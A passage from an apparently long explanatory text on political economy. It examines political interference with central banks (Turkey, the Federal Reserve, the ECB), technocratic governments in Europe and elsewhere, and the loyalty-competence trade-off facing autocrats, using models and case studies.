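However, political interference doesn't always weaken control of inflation. Bolhuis and colleagues classified 32 of the 50 political appointees as orthodox, meaning that they used conventional methods and kept monetary policy separate from government finance. The changes they counted as political include President Mauricio Macri's replacement of his predecessor's governor in Argentina in 2015 with Federico Sturzenegger, an economist who favoured low inflation targets. Expectations of inflation five years ahead rose by about one point after political appointments of unorthodox governors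 but hardly moved after those of orthodox ones.

American evidence casts doubt on whether politicians gain even a short boom from interfering with a central bank. President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chair, to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election. Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* estimates the effects of such pressure from that episode and records of meetings between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. The pressure raised prices strongly and persistently without benefiting the economy. The difference from Bolhuis and colleagues' results may reflect the countries or the type of interference, since they studied changes of governor, mostly in emerging economies.

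### Turkey's governors

Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what nearly all economists think. In July 2019 he dismissed the central bank's governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main rate at 24%. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut it to 8.25% within a year. The lira fell sharply, and Erdoğan dismissed him too in November 2020.

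Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister, then raised the rate to 19%. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase, and the lira lost as much as 15% when markets opened. Ağbal's successor was Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for the ruling party who had criticised high rates in a newspaper column. Under Kavcıoğlu the bank cut rates while inflation was rising. Official annual inflation reached 85% in October 2022.

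Erdoğan won all of these disputes, regardless of the statute or how well his governors understood inflation. He still needed competent people afterwards. In June 2023 he appointed an orthodox finance minister, Mehmet Şimşek, and a new governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, a former banker in the United States. The bank raised its rate from 8.5% to 45% by January 2024. Erkan resigned the next month over newspaper stories that her father had interfered at the bank, which the bank denied. Her deputy took over and raised the rate to 50%. Inflation was still about 31% at the end of 2025.

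Turkey's experience also weakens the idea that visible failure forces politicians to defer to experts. Prices had nearly doubled in a year, yet Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023, when inflation was still about 40%, and he changed policy only after the vote.

### Trump and the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve has seven governors with terms of up to 14 years. By law, the president can remove them only "for cause". In 2025 President Donald Trump repeatedly demanded much lower interest rates, at times as low as 1%. On 25 August he announced that he was dismissing Governor Lisa Cook, an economist whom President Joe Biden had appointed. Trump accused her of making false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Federal Reserve. She denied the accusation. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before.

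Cook sued, and the courts let her keep working while the case proceeded. She voted in September, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a quarter of a point. By the end of the year the rate was between 3.5% and 3.75%, far above what Trump wanted. Officials attributed the cuts to a weaker job market. They might have made the same cuts without pressure, which is why concessions like those Lohmann described are hard to detect in a single case.

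On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Cook in *Trump v. Cook*, and the same day it ended similar protection for the Federal Trade Commission. Cook's expertise did not distinguish her from the officials who lost their jobs. Erika McEntarfer of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, was also an accomplished economist, but no comparable law protected her.

Federal Reserve governors can be removed only for "cause", but the Federal Reserve Act doesn't define the term, so a president who can't dismiss a governor over interest rates can still look for misconduct. Criminal investigations are another form of pressure. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, revealed that the Justice Department had served it with subpoenas over his testimony about building renovations. He said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set rates as the president wished.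 At his final press conference, Powell warned of "legal attacks" on the institution, according to a May speech by Schnabel (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board.

Presidents also choose the Federal Reserve's chair, subject to Senate approval. Trump nominated Kevin Warsh, a former governor who had argued for lower rates, to succeed Powell. The chair has only one of the 12 votes on interest rates, so a president needs several appointees, or persuasive ones, to control the outcome.

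### The European Central Bank's hold over governments

During the euro crisis, central bankers came much closer to dictating to elected governments. Countries that adopt the euro give up the power to create their own money. If depositors and investors withdraw their funds, commercial banks in those countries have to borrow from the European Central Bank (ECB), or from their national central bank through emergency liquidity assistance. The ECB's Governing Council can stop this emergency lending by a two-thirds vote.

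By the autumn of 2010, Irish banks had lost so much other funding that they accounted for about a quarter of the ECB's lending to banks. On 19 November the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to the Irish finance minister, Brian Lenihan, that emergency lending would continue only if Ireland asked for a rescue loan, cut its deficit and restructured its banks. Ireland asked for the loan two days later. It was already discussing one with European officials and the IMF, so the letter may have hastened the decision rather than caused it.

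A dispute in March 2011 is clearer evidence of power. A new Irish government wanted to impose losses on some senior bondholders of its failed banks, which would have saved taxpayers money. Trichet objected, and ministers dropped the plan.

Italy's banks were in better condition in 2011, but its government's borrowing costs were rising. On 5 August, Trichet and Mario Draghi, the head of Italy's central bank, sent Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi a confidential letter. It called for measures including a balanced budget by 2013, easier dismissal of workers and changes to pensions, and suggested passing them by emergency decree. Berlusconi promised to meet the budget target. The ECB began buying Italian bonds three days after the letter, and Italy's borrowing costs fell.

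Once the ECB had begun buying Italian bonds, Berlusconi's coalition abandoned parts of its austerity plan. Borrowing costs rose again, and Berlusconi resigned in November after losing his majority. The ECB had obtained promises from an elected government on matters far outside monetary policy, but it couldn't make that government keep them.

In Greece the dispute was public. Voters elected a left-wing government in January 2015 to end the austerity required by the country's lenders. In February the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as security for its ordinary loans, so Greek banks had to rely on emergency lending. In late June Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras broke off talks and called a referendum on the lenders' terms. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency lending. The government had to close the banks and restrict cash machine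 withdrawals to €60 a day.

On 5 July, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms. Eight days later Tsipras accepted broadly similar ones, because refusing would probably have meant leaving the euro. The ECB and its allies had power over the Greek government.

The ECB's leverage over a country depended on how badly that country's banks or government needed euros, not on superior knowledge. Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's finance minister until July 2015, was an academic economist who understood exactly what the ECB could do. The staff of Greece's central bank had much the same training as the ECB's, but they could not raise the limit on emergency lending to Greek banks by themselves. The ECB knew at least as much about Germany as about Greece, but it could not make similar demands of Germany because German banks could get money elsewhere.

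Weber warned that being indispensable doesn't amount to power, since slaves were indispensable too. But owners could force slaves to work, whereas no Greek or Irish minister could order the ECB to lend, replace its leaders or find another supplier of euros. Changing the ECB's statute generally requires a treaty that every member state accepts, so one government acting alone had practically no way to override the bank. Britain, by contrast, kept its own currency, and the law that made the Bank of England independent in 1998 lets the Treasury give it orders in extreme economic circumstances.

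Competence did matter earlier. European governments would hardly have made the ECB so powerful without trusting central bankers to run it, and they modelled it on the Bundesbank because of that bank's record. But governments granted this authority in the hope of low inflation. The ECB's power over national budgets was largely a side effect that few of them had planned.

Powerful governments also backed the ECB. Germany and other lenders wanted the same concessions from Greece, and national leaders negotiated the final terms. It is therefore hard to tell how much the central bankers contributed to the victory. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent with several masters may gain authority because none of them supervises it closely. In the Greek case, some of the ECB's masters wanted it to put pressure on another. None of these episodes shows what would happen if the ECB defied all the large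 member states at once.

The ECB was also limited in what it could threaten. Cutting off Greek banks might have forced Greece out of the euro and started withdrawals from banks in other countries, so the ECB froze emergency lending rather than ending it. In *Central bank independence under political pressure*, Lehmus and Pitkäranta (2026) apply Lohmann's model to the ECB and other Western central banks. They argue that taking on more tasks beyond stable prices is a key risk to actual independence, and that growing government debt makes this risk worse because heavily indebted governments have more to gain from low interest rates.

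The ECB's power over Ireland weakened as the country recovered. Ireland left its rescue programme in December 2013. As Irish banks regained deposits and the government could borrow from investors again, the ECB lost the means to repeat its demands.

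## Expert cabinets in democracies

When Silvio Berlusconi resigned as Italy's prime minister in November 2011, the president replaced him with Mario Monti, an economics professor who had never stood for election. A few days earlier, Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), had become prime minister of Greece. Both men were technocrats, people who receive political office for their expertise without having won an election or risen through a party. Their appointments look like clear cases of competence turning into formal authority.

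### What counts as a technocratic government

*Defining and classifying technocrat-led and technocratic governments* (McDonnell and Valbruzzi, 2014) classifies a minister or prime minister as a technocrat if, at the time of appointment, the person has never held public office for a party, does not belong to one, and has a reputation for expertise gained outside party politics and directly relevant to the job. The last condition depends on what others believe about the person's competence, which may not have been tested.

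They then sort governments led by technocrats into four types, depending on who sits in the cabinet and whether it can change policy or only keep things running until an election:

| | Mostly party politicians | Mostly technocrats |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps things running | Partisan caretaker | Non-partisan caretaker |
| Can change policy | Technocrat-led partisan government | Full technocratic government |

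McDonnell and Valbruzzi found 24 technocrat-led governments in the 27 democracies of the European Union between the end of the Second World War and June 2013. Eleven were caretakers and seven were technocrat-led partisan governments. Only six were full technocratic governments, the type in which experts hold most of the posts and can also make major changes.

Few of these governments last long. *Technocratic Governments* (Pastorella 2016) counts any government whose prime minister is a technocrat, and lists 36 cases in Europe up to early 2016. Judging by the listed dates, half lasted less than about six months, and roughly a quarter lasted more than a year. The longest run was in Romania, where Nicolae Văcăroiu led three successive cabinets over almost four years in the 1990s.

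### Why parties hand over office

Parties exist largely to win office, so they need a strong reason to vote to give it to an outsider. *Dodging the bullet* (Wratil and Pastorella, 2018) studied 469 government formations in 29 European democracies between 1977 and 2013. Technocratic prime ministers were more likely after political scandals and during recessions. In a version of the analysis in Pastorella's thesis, a scandal raised the probability by about 8 percentage points on average and a recession by about 5. These effects are large because only 5.5% of the governments had a technocratic prime minister.

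Of the 26 technocratic governments in the thesis data, 21 took over when a cabinet collapsed between elections. Countries with powerful presidents or fragmented parliaments were no more likely to have one, although 26 cases are too few to rule out such effects.

One reason governments turn to outsiders in a crisis is that unpopular measures hurt career politicians more than professors. George Papaconstantinou, Greece's finance minister at the start of its debt crisis, later wrote that the crisis was "erasing political careers". Alexiadou and Gunaydin (2019), in *Commitment or Expertise?*, tested this explanation on finance ministers in 13 West European democracies from 1980 to 2014. The share who were technocrats rose from 10% to 26% after the 2008 financial crisis.

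The crisis did not clearly increase the appointment of experts in general, which suggests that prime ministers did not mainly want economic knowledge. If they had, they should also have appointed more elected politicians trained in economics or finance. The electoral system also made a difference. During the crisis, prime ministers tended to choose technocrats in systems where voters choose between candidates of the same party, which makes politicians depend heavily on their personal popularity. Prime ministers tended to choose senior politicians where party leaders control the list of candidates.

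Alexiadou and Gunaydin count any expert who never held elected office as a technocrat, even one with close party ties, which weakens their evidence. Their example is Anders Borg, who advised Sweden's Moderate Party before becoming the country's finance minister in 2006. Borg may have pushed through unpopular reforms because he shared his party's convictions, rather than because he was independent of it.

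Governments also appoint technocrats to reassure lenders. In June 2012 Greece's new prime minister, Antonis Samaras, made the economics professor Yannis Stournaras his finance minister. Samaras could have dismissed him at any time, so it isn't obvious why the appointment would reassure lenders. In *When Technocratic Appointments Signal Credibility*, Alexiadou, Spaniel and Gunaydin (2021) propose that such appointments are reassuring because of what the prime minister gives up to make them.

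A prime minister who appoints a technocrat as finance minister gives up having a loyal party colleague in the post. If lower interest rates are worth that loss only to a prime minister who is determined to repay the country's debts, lenders can take the appointment as evidence of that determination. In data from 21 European countries between 1991 and 2012, governments' borrowing costs fell after such appointments during financial crises. Investors did not reward the appointment of elected politicians who were economists, which suggests that they valued distance from electoral politics more than expertise.

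Comedini's *From Crisis to Technocracy* found that, of twelve eurozone members, only the three worst affected by the euro crisis, Greece, Italy and Portugal, appointed technocratic prime ministers or finance ministers between 2011 and 2015.

Parties may also need an outsider to break a deadlock. *The Political Economy of Technocratic Governments* (Merzoni and Trombetta, 2024) models this as a dispute over a budget, which a government can spend on its own supporters or on public goods that benefit everyone. In the model, technocrats have no supporters to reward, so they would spend it all on public goods, but they take over only if the government and the opposition both agree.

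Suppose that each party values the whole budget at 0.6 if it goes to its own supporters, 0.4 if it goes to public goods and −0.3 if it goes to the other party's supporters. If the government gives its supporters a share *x* and spends the rest on public goods, the opposition's payoff is

0.4(1 − x) − 0.3x = 0.4 − 0.7x

The opposition can obstruct the plan. That wastes a fifth of the budget and gives the plan only an even chance of passing. If it fails, the old budget remains, which would be worth 0.2 to each party without the waste. Writing U for the opposition's payoff from the plan, it accepts if

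U ≥ 0.8 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 0.2), which gives U ≥ 0.133

The government can therefore give its supporters up to 38% of the budget, for a payoff of 0.476. Technocrats would give it a payoff of only 0.4, so it will step aside only if they can make the budget go at least 19% further. A stronger government, with a 90% chance of overcoming obstruction, would require an improvement of about 24%.

In the general model, too, technocrats take office only if they are more competent than politicians, because otherwise the government could adopt their policy and keep its job. But competence here covers anything that lets the government do more with its budget, including cheaper loans from lenders who trust the new prime minister. So the model doesn't show that parties hand over power to get technical knowledge. Parliament also keeps the power to replace the technocrats.

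### Experts among ordinary ministers

Many technocrats serve under elected prime ministers. *Technocratic Ministers in Office in European Countries (2000–2020)* (Vittori, Pilet and colleagues, 2023) covers about 7,000 ministerial appointments in 31 countries. Technocrats received 9.5% of appointments in the 2000s and 14.2% in the 2010s. Their share roughly doubled in Southern Europe but fell in Northern Europe. Nearly a third of the technocrats had been senior civil servants and about a fifth academics. They ran justice and health ministries slightly more often than finance ministries, and only 19 became prime minister. Valbruzzi (2020) concludes in *Technocratic cabinets* that European governments are still overwhelmingly party governments.

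Half of the technocratic ministers had left office after about 12 months, compared with 17 months for party politicians. Vittori and colleagues found that this gap arose because cabinets led by technocrats were short-lived. In cabinets led by party politicians, technocrats stayed in office about as long as their colleagues.

A crisis is a poor predictor of how many experts an ordinary cabinet contains. *Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe* (Pilet, Puleo and Vittori, 2023) examined 7,400 ministerial posts in 307 party-led cabinets and found that unemployment, economic growth, electoral volatility and political polarisation had no significant effect on the share of technocrats. The strongest predictor was the share of the government's parliamentary seats held by populist parties. Other things being equal, the proportion of technocrats was 27 percentage points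 higher in a wholly populist government than in one without populists.

This is surprising, since populists usually attack experts along with the rest of the elite. Pilet and colleagues suggest that populists may share technocrats' dislike of ordinary party politics, want to look reliable, or lack qualified people of their own. They found little support for the last explanation, because parties new to government did not appoint more technocrats.

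The Netherlands had a cabinet of this kind in 2024. Geert Wilders's populist Party for Freedom had won the election, but its coalition partners would not accept him as prime minister. The four parties agreed on Dick Schoof, a senior civil servant and former intelligence chief. In June 2025, after 11 months, Wilders brought down the government by withdrawing his party, and Schoof had no party of his own with which to stop him.

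### Italy from Dini to Draghi

In the early 1990s, the "Clean Hands" investigations into bribery destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for decades. Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, the governor of the central bank, led a mixed cabinet of politicians and experts from 1993 to 1994. Berlusconi then won an election, but the Northern League left his coalition in December 1994. Berlusconi wanted a new election, but only the president can dissolve parliament, and President Oscar Luigi Scalfaro looked for another majority instead. In January 1995 he appointed Lamberto Dini, a former central banker who had been Berlusconi's treasury minister, as prime minister. Pastorella's model implies that the scandal raised the probability of a technocratic government at that point by about 40 percentage points.

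Dini's cabinet contained no members of parliament, and it relied on votes from the centre-left and the Northern League. Its main achievement was an August 1995 law that gradually tied pensions to workers' contributions. When Berlusconi tried to cut pensions the year before, more than a million people marched in Rome. Dini negotiated with the unions first and spared workers who had already contributed for at least 18 years. He resigned in January 1996, when the parties could not agree on keeping him in office. In the April election his own party, allied with the centre-left, won 4.3% of the vote, and he became foreign minister in the centre-left government.

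Monti also owed his appointment to a president. In November 2011 Giorgio Napolitano made him a senator for life and, after Berlusconi resigned, asked him to form a government. The lower house approved Monti's cabinet by 556 votes to 61. Within three weeks the cabinet issued an emergency decree that raised taxes, brought back a property tax on people's main homes and sharply increased the pension age. Parliament passed the decree before Christmas.

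Monti got less of what he wanted as the panic eased. His government planned to stop judges from ordering firms to reinstate workers dismissed for economic reasons. After the unions and the centre-left Democratic Party objected, the law of June 2012 let judges order reinstatement in some cases. Italy's borrowing costs fell a good deal while he was in office, but much of the fall came after Mario Draghi, then head of the ECB, promised in July 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro.

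In December 2012 Berlusconi's party withdrew its support, and Monti resigned after parliament passed the budget. His new centrist alliance came fourth in the February 2013 election with 10.6% of the vote, while the Five Star Movement, a protest party contesting its first general election, won 25.6%. In November 2011, polls had put public confidence in Monti above 70%. His knowledge of economics had not diminished since then, but voters now associated him with higher taxes and later retirement. The Conversation's *Turn of the technocrats tells us parties have failed* adds that by jointly supporting him, the main parties had left opposition to outsiders.

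Draghi himself became prime minister in February 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A small party had left the governing coalition, and President Sergio Mattarella chose Draghi to break the deadlock. Almost every large party joined his government, and politicians held most of the ministries. The Five Star Movement, then the largest party in parliament, first asked its members whether to join, and 59% agreed, according to Noema's *Technocracy Meets Direct Democracy In Italy*. Draghi's government sped up vaccination and reformed the courts. It also agreed with the European Union on a plan to spend about €190 billion in recovery funds.

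In January 2022 Draghi signalled that he was willing to become president, a post filled by a vote of parliament and regional delegates. The parties re-elected Mattarella instead. In July the Five Star Movement refused to take part in a confidence vote over help with living costs. Draghi asked the coalition to renew its commitment to him, but Five Star, the League and Berlusconi's party all declined to vote for him, and he resigned. He did not stand in the September election. Brothers of Italy, the main party that had stayed in opposition, won 26% of the vote, up from 4% in 2018, and its leader, Giorgia Meloni, became prime minister.

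Party politicians in Italy do not last long in government either. According to *Duration and Durability of Italian Ministers*, the country's governments over the past two decades have lasted about 690 days on average. Monti's lasted about 530 and Draghi's about 620, including the weeks they stayed on as caretakers. Some of the technocrats' laws have lasted much longer. The League campaigned against Fornero's pension reform for years, but after entering government in 2018 it only loosened the rules for some workers.

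Italian presidents chose the technocrats, but the parties decided how long they stayed in office. The technocrats could impose measures that the parties were afraid to propose. Once a large party thought it would gain more by withdrawing its support, the prime minister could not stop it.

### Papademos and Carney

Papademos had less freedom than Monti from the beginning. He took over in November 2011 after Prime Minister George Papandreou proposed and then abandoned a referendum on Greece's rescue loan. The two largest parties, New Democracy and Papandreou's PASOK, supplied most of the new cabinet. According to The Conversation, 12 of its 18 ministers had served under Papandreou. The parties gave Papademos the narrow task of completing a second rescue loan and persuading private lenders to accept losses on Greek bonds. He did both by March 2012 and left office in May, after an election in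 which he did not stand. PASOK's share of the vote fell from 44% to 13%, so putting an outsider in charge had not protected it from blame.

Mark Carney had led the central banks of Canada and England but had never held elected office when he became Canada's prime minister in March 2025. He became prime minister by winning the leadership of the governing Liberal Party, with 86% of the vote, so he did not meet McDonnell and Valbruzzi's conditions for a technocrat. On his first day he abolished the unpopular consumer carbon tax, although he had long argued for carbon pricing.

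The Liberals had trailed by more than 20 points in January but won the April election, a few seats short of a majority. Carney's record in financial crises was an advantage while President Donald Trump was imposing tariffs and talking of annexing Canada. He also benefited from replacing the unpopular Justin Trudeau, so the result doesn't show how much voters valued expertise. Unlike Monti in 2013, Carney had an established party with candidates, volunteers and habitual supporters across the country.

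### Interim governments in Bangladesh and Nepal

Sometimes an uprising removes a government before anyone has agreed on a successor. In August 2024 student-led protests forced Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee the country. The students asked for Muhammad Yunus, an economist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on small loans to the poor. The president appointed him, with the army's consent.

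Yunus wanted time to reform the constitution, the courts and the police before an election. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), which expected to win, wanted the election held by the end of 2025, and the army chief also pressed for an early date. In May 2025 Yunus threatened to resign. The next month he and the BNP's leader, Tarique Rahman, agreed on a vote in early 2026. The BNP won by a wide margin in February, and Yunus handed power to Rahman after 18 months in office.

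Nepal's interim government had a shorter and simpler task. In September 2025, protests against corruption and a social media ban left more than 70 people dead and brought down the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli. Thousands of young protesters debated possible successors on Discord, an online chat service, and favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for her rulings against corruption. The president appointed her on condition that she hold an election within six months. The election took place on 5 March 2026, and she handed power to the winner, Balendra Shah, a former mayor of Kathmandu.

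Yunus and Karki were useful because rival groups trusted them more than they trusted one another. Their reputations rested on honesty and independence at least as much as on skill in government. Neither had a party, and the army and police did not depend on them, so either would have found it hard to stay on against the wishes of the main parties. Neither seems to have wanted to, so their departures are weak evidence of what would happen to an ambitious expert in the same position.

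### Popular in surveys, weak at elections

In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries about a system in which experts, rather than elected officials, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. In the median country, 58% called it a good way to govern. But 77% said the same of representative democracy, which means that many people who like the idea of expert rule do not want it to replace elections.

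*Why do people like technocrats* (2024) points out that expertise and independence from parties are separate qualities, although researchers often treat them as one. Independence seems to matter in its own right. When asked about possible health ministers, people in 14 European countries preferred experts without a party to experts who belonged to one, even if they liked the party making the appointment.

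This helps explain why support for experts seldom turns into votes. An expert who runs for office has to found or join a party, and so gives up some of the independence people admired. The question about expert rule also leaves out what the experts would decide, so a pensioner and an employer can both approve while imagining opposite policies. A candidate has to choose between those policies. Technocratic prime ministers have a further handicap, because parties often bring them in to do things voters dislike.

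Jan Fischer, a statistician, was one of the Czech Republic's most popular politicians after leading a technocratic government in 2009 and 2010. He was an early favourite in the presidential election of January 2013 but came third, with 16% of the vote. People who distrust the established parties can vote for a protest party instead of an expert, as a quarter of Italian voters did the following month.

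In the 1930s an American movement, Technocracy Inc., claimed a right to power on the grounds of expertise alone. Its leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to run North America's economy and to replace money with certificates based on energy. Newspapers covered the idea widely in the winter of 1932–33, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Interest collapsed after reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering credentials and after Columbia University, which had hosted his research, cut its ties with him. His followers maintained local branches, but the movement refused to take part in party politics, and no government ever offered it power.

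## How autocrats use able subordinates and guard against them

An elected leader who promotes a dangerously able colleague risks losing office, while an autocrat (a ruler whom no election or court can remove) may lose his freedom or his life. Yet autocrats need people who can collect taxes, run an economy and win wars. They therefore face a *loyalty-competence trade-off*, in which abler subordinates do the work better but are more dangerous.

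### The dictator and his vizier

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents what the political scientist Gehlbach calls the first model of this trade-off. Viziers were chief ministers to Muslim rulers, and in the model the word stands for any powerful deputy. An able vizier is a risk even if he wants the same things as a mediocre one, because he can better judge whether a plot against the ruler will succeed. In the earlier flood barrier example, by contrast, the expert was a risk because he wanted a taller barrier than the minister did.

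In simplified form, the order of moves is:

1. The dictator picks a vizier, knowing how able each candidate is.
2. A challenger appears, who may be strong or weak, and offers the vizier a reward for changing sides.
3. The vizier judges the challenger's strength. The abler he is, the more often he is right.
4. The vizier stays loyal or joins the plot.
5. If the plot succeeds, he collects the reward. If it fails, the dictator punishes him, usually with death.

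Suppose one challenger in three is strong, and a plot succeeds only if the challenger is strong and the vizier helps. Compared with staying loyal, the vizier gains 3 if he betrays the ruler and the plot succeeds, and loses 5 if it fails. Betrayal is worthwhile on average only if he is more than 62.5% sure the challenger is strong, because at 62.5% the expected gain and loss are equal (0.625 × 3 = 0.375 × 5).

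A mediocre vizier judges challengers correctly 70% of the time. When one looks strong to him, the probability that he is right is

(1/3 × 0.7) / (1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.54

That isn't enough, so he always stays loyal. For a vizier who judges correctly 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.82, so he changes sides whenever a challenger looks strong. He therefore brings down the dictator in 30% of the cases where a challenger appears (1/3 × 0.9).

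The able vizier may still be worth hiring. Suppose that ruling is worth 1.2 to the dictator with the able vizier's help and 1 with the mediocre one's, and that a dictator who falls gets nothing:

| Chance that a challenger appears | Dictator's expected payoff with the able vizier | With the mediocre vizier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Above about 56%, the dictator does better with the mediocre vizier. Egorov and Sonin's main result is likewise that weak and vulnerable dictators are the ones who sacrifice competence.

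Harsher punishment is a poor way to keep an able vizier loyal, and it works less well as his advantage in judgement grows. In this example, the dictator would have to raise the vizier's loss for a failed plot from 5 to 13.5. If the vizier were right 99% of the time, the loss would have to be almost 150, and a dictator who already executes traitors can add little to the punishment. Egorov and Sonin also point out that a dictator can punish only if he survives, and that nobody can make him keep his promises to reward loyalty.

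In The Moscow Times' *Why yes men are so incompetent* (2013), one of the model's two creators called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts. The model leaves out the possibility that the vizier wants the throne for himself. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model that includes coups by viziers, in which the ruler may choose not to have one.

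Egorov and Sonin later added repression to their analysis in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. A dictator who represses his opponents is safer for the moment but has more to lose if he falls, so he cares even more about loyalty. He ends up with subordinates who are less able to stop him from making disastrous decisions.

### Subordinates with somewhere else to go

An able subordinate can also endanger a ruler by doing little to save him. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models officials who may find work under the next ruler. Suppose a post is worth 10 to any official, and that after a change of ruler an able official has an 80% chance of getting a similar post and a mediocre one has a 10% chance. If the dictator falls, the able official loses 2 on average and the mediocre one loses 9, so the mediocre official will take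 greater risks to protect the dictator.

In Zakharov's model, dictators who value economic performance hire more capable subordinates and lose power sooner. Long-lived dictatorships therefore do not necessarily have better-run economies, even though their rulers have had more time to learn.

Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to armies, which can betray a ruler by refusing to put down an uprising as well as by seizing power themselves. Paine argues that rulers fear able armies mainly because such armies can expect to survive a change of regime. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), McMahon and Slantchev rejected the idea of choosing weak guards, arguing that a ruler always does better with skilled ones and should limit the guards' resources instead.

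These theories are hard to test because rulers don't disclose their suspicions. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* looks for signs of them in the dismissals of cabinet ministers in sub-Saharan Africa since independence. A minister's risk of dismissal rose at first, then fell once he was entrenched. We would expect this pattern if ministers become more capable of staging a coup over time and rulers remove most of them before they become too dangerous. The study concludes that rulers' fear of coups is a large part of why competence is scarce in these governments. But the timing of dismissals can't show whether the dismissed ministers were more able than those who stayed.

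### Mao's weak colleagues

The political scientist Victor Shih, who also worked on the study of Central Committee promotions, argues in *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) that Mao Zedong deliberately surrounded himself with vulnerable people late in life. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a rushed attempt at industrialisation, had caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people and damaged his standing with senior colleagues. He pushed many of those colleagues aside during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966.

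Some of their replacements were generals from the Fourth Front Army, whose leader had broken with Mao in the 1930s. Mao could use this history against them at any time. Others were radicals with hardly any following in the army or the government. Wang Hongwen, for example, had worked in security at a Shanghai cotton mill before he became the party's third-ranking leader in 1973, in his thirties.

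The generals were experienced commanders, and were "weak" only in that they lacked secure political standing. Mao could tolerate ability in a subordinate he could easily destroy. In 1973 he recalled Deng Xiaoping, a veteran leader he had purged several years earlier, because the prime minister was dying and the government needed a capable manager. Deng got the railways and steelworks running again, but Mao dismissed him again in April 1976.

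Mao died that September. Within a month, other leaders had arrested Wang and three fellow radicals, including Mao's widow. Deng returned in 1977 and soon overshadowed Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, with help from friends among the party's veterans and generals. Choosing weak colleagues seems to have protected Mao, but it left his heirs defenceless. Shih argues that later leaders also preferred weak successors, which made it easier for Xi Jinping to concentrate power after 2012.

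### Underachievers in Argentina's secret police

Appointments to a secret police force are particularly sensitive because its agents know how to conspire without detection. *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Scharpf and Gläßel, 2020) studies Argentina's Intelligence Battalion 601, which directed the kidnapping and killing of suspected subversives between 1975 and 1983. Its data cover all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom served in the battalion. It uses each officer's rank in his graduating class as a measure of his ability before his career began.

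An average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he had graduated at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he had graduated at the bottom. Weak graduates were also more likely to start in the department that carried out the kidnappings.

Scharpf and Gläßel explain this mainly by what the officers themselves wanted. The Argentine army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over for promotion. Weak graduates could save their careers by taking on gruesome work that top graduates, who had good prospects, didn't need. Serving in the battalion extended an officer's army career by an average of 16 months, and agents also retired at higher ranks than comparable colleagues. Within the battalion, academy results no longer predicted promotion. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that superiors who had done badly themselves didn't want subordinates who might overtake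 them.

The result fits the loyalty-competence trade-off, but it doesn't show that Argentina's rulers feared clever officers. The rulers may have just accepted whoever volunteered. In the rest of the army, top graduates were much more likely to become generals, and generals ruled the country from 1976. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), Scharpf thinks the same career pressures operate in terrorist groups, criminal networks and companies.

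### The removal of China's top generals

The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, had seven members in 2022, including Xi as chairman. By the autumn of 2026 only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin were left. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including the commission members He Weidong and Miao Hua. In January 2026 it announced an investigation of two more members, Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported their removal from the state's version of the commission on 28 August, and the party's leaders expelled them on 21 September.

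China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the official charges in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Investigators accused both men of forming cliques, being disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taking huge bribes to help others win promotion. The party sent their cases to military prosecutors. It said the fight against corruption had made the armed forces more united and more effective in combat.

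Outside observers have been less sure how the removals affect China's ability to fight. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) interpreted them as tightening Xi's control but raising doubts about China's readiness for war, especially over Taiwan. In August, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. Li's *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, that China had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022.

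In October the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsions and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's leading body of about two dozen people. Zhang also helps oversee discipline in the armed forces. Mingda Qiu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks Xi regards corruption as an existential challenge for the party (Wu 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). Other analysts told reporters that the campaign now also targets officials who perform badly.

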